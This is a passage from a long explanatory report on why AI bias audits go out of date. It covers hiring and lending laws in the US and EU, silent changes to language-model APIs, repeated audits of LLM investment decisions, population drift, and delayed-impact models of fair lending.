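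But a ban works only if someone notices the violation, and a rejected applicant can't calculate a selection rate from the one decision they see. The new law doesn't require the yearly check for disparities that the 2024 act would have required, so companies can avoid finding out about them.

### California and Illinois

California encourages employers to test for bias but doesn't require it. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, confirm that California's employment discrimination law covers automated decisions. Employers must keep the related records for four years. If an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. An employer with a three-year-old audit of an earlier version of its system would therefore have a weaker defence than one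 that had tested the current version last month. The rules don't set a maximum age for an audit.

In September 2026 California also passed two laws on AI auditing (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These laws could affect who carries out a bias audit and how independent that auditor has to be. As Fox-Sowell describes them, though, neither law requires employers or lenders to commission a bias audit, and neither sets a fairness criterion or a schedule.

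Separate California privacy rules take effect on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper, they will let people opt out of automated decisions that substantially replace human judgement, unless the company offers an appeal to a human reviewer. This may help individuals, but it doesn't involve comparing groups.

Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating in decisions from recruitment to dismissal. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected trait. Employers must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions, but they don't have to audit it.

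Because the Illinois ban covers a tool's effects, it applies every day the employer uses the tool. An employer whose tool was fair in January could break the law in June if different people applied, even if the software stayed the same. In principle this handles change over time better than a yearly audit does, but the employer won't know the tool has become unfair unless it keeps checking. Another Illinois law, signed in July 2026, requires yearly independent audits, but it covers the safety of the most advanced AI models, not discrimination by employers.

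### Federal policy and Mobley v. Workday

No general federal law requires a bias audit, and the government has been weakening disparate-impact liability, one of the main reasons to do one voluntarily. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). He argued in the order that the threat of liability pushes employers to take race into account to avoid unequal outcomes. Defenders of the rules reply that unnecessary barriers can exclude people even when no one can prove intent, which seems especially relevant to software that nobody designed to discriminate.

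Agencies followed the order. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The changes to credit regulation and the department's opinion on employment law came in 2026. Another executive order, also from December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and EPIC reports that the Justice Department moved to join xAI's case against Colorado.

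Private lawsuits can continue without the agencies. The most important one on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed it in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. Workday argued that the employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, which could make a software provider directly liable for discrimination.

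In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday could still ask the court later to break up the group.

The case involves years of decisions by many employers, and possibly many versions of the software. One year's audit would cover only a small part of that period. New York's audits wouldn't help with this claim because they don't cover age.

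### What each law requires, and when

The table covers only checks, notices and records. Bans on discrimination apply at all times, whether or not a law also requires a check.

| Law | Before use | At fixed intervals | When the system changes | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider examines data for bias and assesses the system; some deployers assess its impact on rights | None | New assessment after a substantial modification | Provider monitors performance and compliance; deployer monitors operation and keeps logs |
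| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent bias audit; notice to candidates | New audit every year | None | None beyond the yearly audit |
| Colorado, 2024 act (repealed before it took effect) | Impact assessment | New assessment every year | New assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification | Reports to the attorney general |
| Colorado, 2026 law (from January 2027) | Notice to the people affected | None | Developer notifies deployers | Explanation and human review after an adverse decision; records for three years |
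| California employment rules | None, though testing can help in court | None | None | Records for four years |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No bias audit reported | No bias audit reported | No bias audit reported | No bias audit reported |
| Illinois employment law | Notice to workers | None | None | None |
| US federal employment law | No bias audit | None | None | No monitoring of AI tools |

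## How an audit goes out of date when the model or the applicants change

The lender's impact ratio of 0.786 holds only for one version of its model and one set of applicants. Either can change for reasons unrelated to the system's decisions, as Barcelona's yearly shortlisting figures suggest.

### Retraining by the deployer

A deployer that runs its own model usually retrains it on newer data. The new version can treat the groups differently from the old one even if its overall accuracy is the same, so checking only overall accuracy would miss the change. Suppose the lender's old model approved 80 per cent of good borrowers in both groups, and the retrained model approves 85 per cent in A and 72.5 per cent in B. The false positive rates stay at 20 per cent. The retrained model approves 30 more good borrowers in A and 30 fewer in B, so it still gets 80 per cent of all its decisions right.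 But the impact ratio falls from 0.786 to 0.695, and the model no longer satisfies equal opportunity.

*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) cites a study in which retraining a model on the same data changed individual patients' predictions but not the model's overall ability to rank patients by risk. Another study it cites found that repeated retraining changed predictions more for some sociodemographic groups than for others.

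A regulator could require an updated model to give the same answers as before on the cases the auditor tested. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) argues that under one such proposal, the test cases restrict the model so much that it would stay essentially the same, so the company couldn't improve it.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A deployer knows when it has retrained its own model, but many companies rent a language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google. Their software requests a model by name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. The provider can change the model, its safety filters, its standing instructions or the hardware, and the customer may never find out.

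*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A program sends the letter "x" to a model and requests the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely next pieces of text. These probabilities fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the program compares averages over many requests. The researchers checked 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months.

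The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. They found none at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might expect to be especially stable. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two refused to give details and two didn't reply.

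The 37 cases don't amount to 37 failed audits, because the method can't identify what changed. In one case, the provider had probably only altered how the system splits text into pieces. The method also works only on endpoints that reveal the probabilities, as 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did. But hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, so a deployer could easily afford to use them to decide when to audit again.

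### The same audit a year later

A change in the model matters to an auditor only if it changes the audit's result. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether it does by repeating one audit three times over 13 months. Each language model acted as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning tool, decided whether to invest and named an amount in euros. The founder's name suggested a man or a woman from one of six origin groups. The founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. Each model judged each of the 216 resulting founders 25 times per pitch.

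The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. The second and third, in September and October 2026, covered six models each, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. The October round added five more pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 requests.

On the original pitch, every model gave more money to elite graduates in every round. Education isn't a protected trait, and an investor may have good reasons to value it, so Facchini doesn't call this preference unfair. It made a good test case because it was large and appeared in every model.

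By September 2026, Facchini could no longer audit three of the four original models in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the platform that hosted DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each trait raised or lowered the amount GPT-4.1 invested. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect.

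| Founder's trait | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
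| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The baseline for names is White American names, and the baseline for countries is US universities. The preference for elite graduates fell from €16,950 to €12,966 on an average investment of roughly €120,000.

Taken together, the nine effects changed more over the year than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single change passed the strictest test, which accounts for the small number of names and the nine comparisons. It is therefore fairly clear that the overall pattern changed, but much less clear which effects changed. The effect for women moved about as much in the last five weeks as in the whole year before, so its movement may well be noise.

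Facchini sent identical text in both years, so different applicants can't explain the difference. But the 2025 records don't show which model answered, so we can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name.

### When a successor replaces the audited model

When a provider withdraws a model, companies using it normally move to the provider's next one. Facchini therefore compared each 2025 model with the successor its provider offered in September 2026.

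| Provider | Elite preference, 2025 model | Elite preference, successor | Preference for women, 2025 model | Preference for women, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 (€16,950) | 0.34 (€24,987) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Google | 0.42 (€32,141) | 0.41 (€21,051) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (€31,421) | 0.77 (€75,055) | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Mistral | 0.23 (€24,084) | 0.51 (€19,691) | 0.07 | 0.19 |

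The conclusion depends on the unit of measurement. At Mistral, the elite preference more than doubled when measured in standard deviations but fell in euros, because the new model's investments varied much less from one founder to another.

DeepSeek's preference for elite graduates also became stronger in choosing whom to fund and weaker in setting the amounts. The old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the new one funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have reported a large improvement.

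The overall pattern of effects differed between the old and new model at all four providers, but after correction for all 36 comparisons, only DeepSeek's increases for elite graduates and for women remained clear. Some of the other differences could be ordinary instability. The preference for elite graduates in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same model name. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same period, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single round. Facchini retested each of these models only once, which isn't enough to know how much their results normally vary.

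From these results Facchini theorises that a bias can outlast the evidence from an audit, because the bias persists across a whole class of models and the evidence applies to one model only until the provider changes it. The remedy would be to audit successive models from a provider instead of just one. Facchini developed this theory after seeing the first two rounds, so those rounds can't test it. Before the third round, Facchini predicted that the models would favour elite graduates whatever the start-up sold. This held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. But the size of the preference varied a lot with the pitch, and testing different pitches on the same two days can't show that a bias lasts for years.

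Other biases have not persisted. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini (2024) slightly favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no clear gap. An auditor who assumed in 2023 that at least the direction of the bias would hold would have been wrong within about a year.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the providers' public documents and contracts. For generally available models, OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before a shutdown and Anthropic promises 60 days. Together AI, the platform that hosted DeepSeek's model, gives two to three weeks, and Google states no minimum for its stable models. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

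In the two cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. Mistral gave three months, and so did OpenAI when it announced in October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 in January. But OpenAI gave a full six months for GPT-5.1, from 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027, according to its own list.

A New York employer can rely on a bias audit for a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods. Shutdown notices also don't cover smaller changes. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and the same weights. On 8 October Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog that deployers would have to know to check. A company can avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the model.

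### Changes in who applies and who repays

Even if a model stays the same, its audit result can differ next year because the applicants have changed. A change in the number of applicants alone does not affect the group approval rates. If twice as many people from group B apply to the lender and they resemble the earlier ones, the lender still approves 44 per cent of them and the ratio stays at 0.786.

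The ratio does change if the mix of applicants within a group changes. For instance, the lender might advertise in a wealthier suburb and attract members of B with higher incomes. Such shifts can be sudden. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) cite a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis-detection model after alerts rose by 43 per cent in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, when the patients and their symptoms changed.

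A group's base rate can also change. Suppose new jobs in the area raise the share of B's applicants who would repay from 40 to 45 per cent, while the model's error rates stay the same. The lender now approves 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 47 per cent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
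| Selection rate | 56% | 44% | 47% |
| Positive predictive value | 85.7% | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.786 | 0.839 |

The lender failed the four-fifths rule last year with a ratio of 0.786 and passes it this year with 0.839, using the same model. The ratio rose because group B's base rate rose, and a base rate of 41.4 per cent would have been enough to pass. If B's base rate had fallen to 35 per cent instead, the ratio would have dropped to 0.732, and the lender might have had to explain a decline it did nothing to cause. With only 1,000 applicants in each group, an auditor also couldn't distinguish this year's rise from chance.

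Asiaee and Aryan (2026) analyze the general case in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. When only base rates change, equalized odds is unaffected, but demographic parity and predictive parity can both fail. A useful model that satisfies demographic parity before the change will still satisfy it afterwards only if the changes in the two groups offset each other. For the lender, whose error rates are equal across groups, both base rates would have to move by the same number of percentage points.

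Asiaee and Aryan therefore consider equalized odds attractive where base rates are likely to shift. Their proof assumes that applicants who would repay have the same mix of characteristics as before, and that applicants who would default do too. That assumption could easily fail in a recession, when people with steady incomes and clean records lose their jobs and default. The model would approve many of them, so its false positive rate would rise, perhaps more in one group than in the other.

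*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that when researchers applied a model that predicts prolonged opioid use to US veterans, it became worse at ranking patients by risk, particularly in some vulnerable groups. Disparities remained even after retraining. Prolonged use was more common among the veterans, but a change in base rates alone can't affect how well a model ranks the people within a group, so the veterans must have differed in other ways too.

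### When the same traits predict a different outcome

The link between people's traits and the outcome can change as well. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, with data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born from 1979 to 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, based on traits such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty. They applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who came of age when arrests were less common.

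The models were accurate on average for the older group. For the younger group, one model overestimated the chance of arrest by about 89 per cent and another, which used more information, by 56 per cent. A court using the first model would have overstated the younger group's risk by about 67 to 122 per cent, depending on the racial or ethnic group.

Lowering every prediction by the same proportion wouldn't fix this, because the traits' predictive value had changed. On average, only 53 per cent of the younger people whom the old models placed in the riskiest quarter were also placed there by models trained on the younger group. The researchers built these models themselves and did not test a tool used by a court, but a court's tool would rest on the same assumption that old patterns still hold.

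Changes in house prices can have the same effect on property tax. In Cook County, Illinois, an official assessor estimates the value of each home and the owner pays tax in proportion. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) shows that the county had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home worth half as much as another was typically assessed at a 38 per cent higher share of its price. By 2020, just before the next reassessment, that figure had fallen to about 30 per cent. The county had not changed any of its valuations, but prices had risen faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods.

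The county then introduced a machine-learning model. It removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes in Chicago in 2021, but made no measurable difference in the southern suburbs in 2023, partly because changes in the market had already reduced the bias there. Prices in the fastest-rising neighbourhoods also stalled that year, which left the new values there too high. Someone who studied only one of these places could have wrongly credited or blamed the model for the effects of market changes.

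Liu recommends auditing when the market moves instead of on fixed dates. This makes sense for homes, since new sale prices become public every month. It would be harder for a lender, which may wait years to learn that a group's base rate has changed.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

The longest record of such changes comes from medicine. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as a model's performance changing differently for different groups. Davis and colleagues looked for it in 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Using operations from 2013, they trained three models to predict whether a patient would die, be readmitted or get pneumonia within 30 days. They measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

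Overall accuracy fell in all three models, but the gaps between groups did not all move the same way:

- Accuracy was 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men at the start, and this gap widened in all three models.
- In the pneumonia model, accuracy was 1.3 points higher for Black than for White patients at the start. It then fell faster for Black patients, and the gap grew, so it had probably reversed first.
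- In the readmission model, the gaps between Black and White patients stayed about the same even though the model got worse overall.

The models were more accurate for women, but that didn't mean they served women better. Women had fewer complications, so a model could often be right by predicting none. At the start, the share of future pneumonia cases that the pneumonia model caught was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men.

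In the pneumonia model, the match between predicted and actual risk got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap between them. An auditor who recorded only that gap would have reported that the model had become fairer.

Davis and colleagues also recalibrated versions of the models whenever predictions drifted too far from actual outcomes in the whole patient population, which happened two to six times per model. The updates returned the accuracy gap between women and men to near its original size for readmissions, reduced its growth for deaths and left it unchanged for pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, they didn't close the racial gap either. They also improved the match between predicted and actual risk more for men than for women, which undid the narrowing. About 91 per cent of the patients were men, so an update designed to fit everyone on average mostly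 fits men.

The study was exploratory, and Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests. The models imitated a widely used surgical risk calculator but were not themselves in use. The results are still strong evidence against the idea that regular updates will keep a model fair without separate checks for each group.

### Telling a changed model from changed applicants

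Both kinds of change can happen in the same year. If the lender introduces the retrained model described earlier just as B's base rate rises to 45 per cent, the next audit will find an impact ratio of 0.739.

| | Last year's applicants | This year's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.786 | 0.839 |
| Retrained model | 0.695 | 0.739 |

The retraining did roughly twice as much damage as the fall from 0.786 to 0.739 suggests, but B's better repayment offset about half of it.

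An auditor can find out whether the model or the applicants changed by running the old model on the new applications or the new model on the old ones, though *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) shows that comparisons across an update can also lead to false conclusions. The auditor can't run the first test if the provider has withdrawn the old model. The second test requires the old applications and a record of each applicant's group, which EU law may require a company to delete. Facchini could rule out a change in the applicants only because the exact text of every 2025 request was still on file.

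## How decisions change the people they are made about

The applicants in the last section changed for reasons outside the lender's control, such as new jobs in the area. But a lender's own decisions also change its future applicants. A borrower who repays builds a good credit record, while one who defaults may struggle to borrow for years.

### Delayed impact and performativity

Delayed impact is the later change a decision causes in people's circumstances. Performativity is the broader idea that using a model changes the population it makes predictions about. *Performative Prediction* (2020) writes D(θ) for the population that results from using a model with settings θ, which here include the cut-off. The earlier audit formulas used a population D_t that depended only on the date. If the population also depends on the model, an auditor who compares two models on the same data misses part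 of the difference between them.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes delayed impact as one special case of performative prediction. Another is a navigation app that recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested. A third is a school district that predicts which students won't graduate and then helps them, so that some of its predictions turn out wrong.

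Loans can work the other way, because a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real default rate. If the lender predicts 10 per cent, 15 per cent default. If the lender then retrains its model to predict 15 per cent, 17.5 per cent default. With each retraining, the predictions rise towards 20 per cent, where they would match the real rate.

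A model that retraining no longer changes is "performatively stable". An auditor would find the stable model in this example perfectly calibrated, although the interest rate caused half of the defaults. A model is "performatively optimal" if it has the smallest errors on the population it creates, and a stable model isn't necessarily optimal. Here the average squared error is 0.1 + 0.3θ, where θ is the predicted risk. It is 0.16 at the stable prediction of 20 per cent, but only 0.10 if the lender predicts no risk. That prediction is 10 points too low, but fewer people default, so their outcomes are easier to predict.

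### A one-step model of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether common fairness criteria leave a disadvantaged group better off after one round of loans. Their model works as follows:

1. Each applicant has a credit score x, and π(x) is the share of a group with that score.
2. An applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x), which is the same in both groups.
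3. The bank approves a share τ(x) of the applicants with each score. In practice it approves everyone above a cut-off, which can differ between groups.
4. A repaid loan adds c₊ points to the borrower's score, and a default removes c₋ points. A refusal changes nothing.

The expected change for a borrower with score x is Δ(x) = ρ(x)c₊ − (1 − ρ(x))c₋. The change in a group's mean score adds this up over everyone the bank approves:

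Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Liu and colleagues' experiment assumes that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 150 / 225, or two thirds.

The hypothetical lender's original rule has an impact ratio of 0.786, so to reach demographic parity it approves 120 more people in group B. These applicants are riskier, and only 48 of them repay.

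| | A, under either rule | B, original rule | B, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 560 | 440 | 560 |
| Repay (+75 points each) | 480 | 320 | 368 |
| Default (−150 points each) | 80 | 120 | 192 |
| Total change in points | +24,000 | +6,000 | −1,200 |
| Change in the mean score of all 1,000 | +24 | +6 | −1.2 |

An auditor who calculated the impact ratio would report that it had risen from 0.786 to a perfect 1.0. But B's mean score now falls by 1.2 points instead of rising by 6. The mean score also doesn't measure what 48 people bought with loans they could repay.

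The original rule also widens the gap between the groups. It satisfies equalized odds and raises both groups' scores, but A's mean score rises by 18 points more than B's. Under demographic parity, the gap widens by 25.2 points.

The lender could pass the four-fifths rule by approving only eight more applicants from B, which would do the group little harm. If 40 per cent of those applicants repay, as in the larger group of 120, B's mean still rises by about 5.5 points. The gain disappears after 100 extra approvals.

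### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues draw this relationship as an "outcome curve", with a group's selection rate on the horizontal axis and the change in its mean score on the vertical axis. The curve starts at zero because scores don't change if the bank makes no loans. It rises at first because the bank lends to the safest applicants first. Each further applicant is riskier, so the curve flattens and peaks when the next borrower has a two-thirds chance of repaying. After that, each loan lowers the mean, and the total change eventually becomes negative.

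A bank that only wants profit normally stops before the peak. It loses the whole loan if a borrower defaults and earns only interest if the borrower repays, so Liu and colleagues assume that it demands a higher chance of repayment than the borrower needs to benefit. Under this assumption, a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's mean score. This gives a baseline for judging a fairness criterion:

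| Group's selection rate | Change in its mean score |
|---|---|
| Below the profit-maximising rate | Rises, but less than under profit maximisation |
| Somewhat above the profit-maximising rate | Rises more than under profit maximisation |
| Well past the peak | Rises, but less than under profit maximisation |
| At the harm threshold | Stays the same |
| Above the harm threshold | Falls |

For the lender's group B, the harm threshold is a selection rate of 54 per cent. Demographic parity requires 56.

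### When fairness criteria help and when they harm

Both demographic parity and equal opportunity can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Each can push the bank to lend more to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. If the increase is moderate, the new borrowers are people who benefit from a loan but weren't profitable enough to get one before.

Demographic parity does harm when it leads a bank to lend too much to the disadvantaged group, which is more likely if that group is small. The bank has to choose one selection rate for both groups. If most of its customers belong to the other group, it earns most by staying close to the most profitable rate for that group and accepting some losses on the minority. That rate may be above the point where lending starts to harm the minority. Equal opportunity can cause harm in the same way.

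Equal opportunity is often more cautious than demographic parity, because a group with fewer good borrowers needs fewer loans to reach the same true positive rate. Liu and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can avoid a decline that demographic parity causes if the two groups' scores have the same distribution, shifted lower for one group, and repayment rises in a straight line with the score. The proof also assumes, plausibly, that lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average score would help the group.

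But equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend too little to the disadvantaged group. If that group contains a few very safe borrowers and many very risky ones, a profit-maximising bank might already approve a larger share of the group's good borrowers than of the other group's. To equalise these shares, the bank could lend less to the disadvantaged group than before. Demographic parity can't have this effect if the group starts with the lower overall approval rate. So neither criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group, and choosing between them requires knowing the full distribution of scores.

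Both criteria look better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. The bank then lends the group too little even by its own standards, so a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to push lending past the harm threshold.

### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They compared white people with Black people, who made up 18 per cent of the simulated population. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose the 75-point gain and the 150-point loss.

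They tried two kinds of bank. The first loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even on a borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. Under demographic parity, this bank lent so much to Black applicants that their mean score fell. Under equal opportunity, their mean score rose about as much as it did under profit maximisation.

The second bank loses ten times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, so it needs a 91 per cent chance of repayment to break even. None of the rules lowered Black applicants' mean score in this case, because such a strict bank turns away many people with a 67 to 91 per cent chance of repaying, who would benefit from a loan on average. Even demographic parity didn't expand lending far enough to cause harm. Whether the same criterion helped or harmed the same people therefore depended on how much the bank loses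 on a default, which a fairness audit doesn't usually record.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead aim directly at raising the disadvantaged group's mean score, while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. This would avoid loans that are likely to hurt the borrower. But the bank would need a good estimate of how loans affect scores, and an error in that estimate could lead it to harm the people it meant to help.

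### Lending over many rounds

A one-step model can't show whether effects build up or cancel out over time. Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues at Google extended Liu's lending problem to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the software they built for it. In each round, a simulated bank sets its cut-offs and lends, the borrowers repay or default, and their scores go up or down before the next round.

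They found that a bank can have equal true positive rates in every round and unequal ones overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears in the total. Suppose our lender approves 80 per cent of good borrowers in both groups in the first year. In the second year it approves only 60 per cent in both, while the number of good borrowers applying from group B doubles.

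| | Good borrowers in A | Approved in A | Good borrowers in B | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 600 | 480 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Year 2 | 600 | 360 (60%) | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Both years | 1,200 | 840 (70%) | 1,200 | 800 (67%) |

The lender would pass an equal-opportunity audit in each year but fail a strict audit that pooled the years. Neither result is simply wrong, because the yearly figures compare people who applied under the same rules, while the pooled figure reflects that more of B's good borrowers applied when loans were harder to get.

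Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) report in *Simulating Eutopia* that in the Google team's simulations, a bank following the equal opportunity rule harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a profit-maximising bank didn't. In the one-step experiment, the two banks had produced similar changes in that group's scores.

### When people stop applying

The Google simulations kept the pool of applicants fixed. But people who expect a refusal may not apply, and an audit of applications will miss them. If a random half of B's applicants stopped applying, our lender would make 220 loans to B instead of 440, but its impact ratio would stay the same.

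Palit and colleagues built a simulator, Eutopia, in which loan applications depend on past lending decisions. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with characteristics based on a standard dataset of adult incomes in which men are richer. A person who repays a loan becomes wealthier. Each group's application rate rises with its mean wealth, and also rises temporarily after each approval. A group that gets few loans therefore applies less often, and the lender learns less about it.

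The lender in the simulator is a learning algorithm that optimizes for both profit and a fairness goal. The fairness goal concerns either decisions, measured by true positive rates, or outcomes, measured by the groups' mean wealth. The table shows averages over ten runs for a lender that accounts for how people respond to its decisions.

| Lender's goal | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
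|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit and a small gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit and a small gap in mean wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Profit and more wealth for the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Profit and more total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

Equalising true positive rates, so that good applicants were equally likely to be approved whether they were men or women, did little to reduce the wealth gap. The lender met this goal early and then made decisions almost as if profit were its only goal. Men started out richer, applied about four times as often and got about four times as many loans per person. Women gradually dropped out of the pool. The share of women who got a loan in a given period peaked at 5 to 7 per cent and then fell to 1.8 per cent, while the share of men kept rising.

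Penalising the wealth gap almost eliminated it but reduced profit by about a third. Nearly everyone in both groups also got a loan at some point, whereas 15 to 26 per cent of each group never did under the goals based on true positive rates.

Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should measure fairness by outcomes, but their results support a narrower conclusion because only one of the three outcome goals worked. The other two left larger wealth gaps than pursuing profit alone, this time in women's favour. Two goals based on true positive rates, which the table leaves out, produced smaller average gaps than those two outcome goals, although the results varied widely between runs.

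The simulator's design also favours generous lending. A default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so a loan can never make a borrower poorer. The decline that Liu and colleagues found therefore cannot happen in Eutopia. Palit and colleagues say they reproduce the delayed impact of fairness, but they show a gap that widens while both groups get richer.

People might also leave because they think the system is unfair, even if they could still get a loan. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who opt out after repeated unjust refusals and who also consider what happens to their peers.

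### Repeated selection on merit

In these lending models, the groups differ from the start. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, ask whether a lasting gap can develop between two identical groups when every decision is fair. Their example is a college with places for a fraction α < 1/2 of the population. People are either "high" or "low" types, and the college admits high types first. Within each type it admits the same share of both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds in every generation.

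A person who goes to college becomes or remains a high type with probability p. A high type who doesn't get in is much less likely to stay one, and a low type who doesn't get in stays low. The next generation starts from the resulting mix of types.

If these chances are the same for both groups, any gap closes on average, and the share of high types in each group settles at αp. With places for 30 per cent of people and a 90 per cent success rate, this share is 27 per cent. Near this level, the formulas imply that a gap halves in about five generations. With a 99 per cent success rate, halving the gap would take nearly 50 generations, because a college education would almost guarantee that an advantage passed to the next generation.

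Chance keeps opening new gaps between groups, especially small ones. When there are places for only 10 per cent of people and each group has about ten people, all the high types can end up in one group for a while. This matters little for a national university system, but it could matter for promotions in a small firm.

Pokharel and colleagues then add a small advantage for whichever group is ahead. Rejected members of the leading group get an extra chance, ε, of being high types in the next generation, perhaps because they know more successful people. Even a small ε makes the gap permanent. If ε is 3 percentage points and the other figures stay the same, solving the model's equations gives about 35 per cent high types in the leading group and 20 per cent in the other. The other group is eventually shut out of college entirely if ε reaches

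2α(1 − p) / (1 − 2α)

which is 15 percentage points here.

An auditor who checked equalized odds would pass this college in every generation. In the 3-point case, the college would admit about 37 per cent of one group and 23 per cent of the other, an impact ratio of 0.61. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule instead would find this disparity, but couldn't tell from the ratio whether it came from the college's decisions or from the social networks outside it.

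### When a fairer rule also benefits the lender

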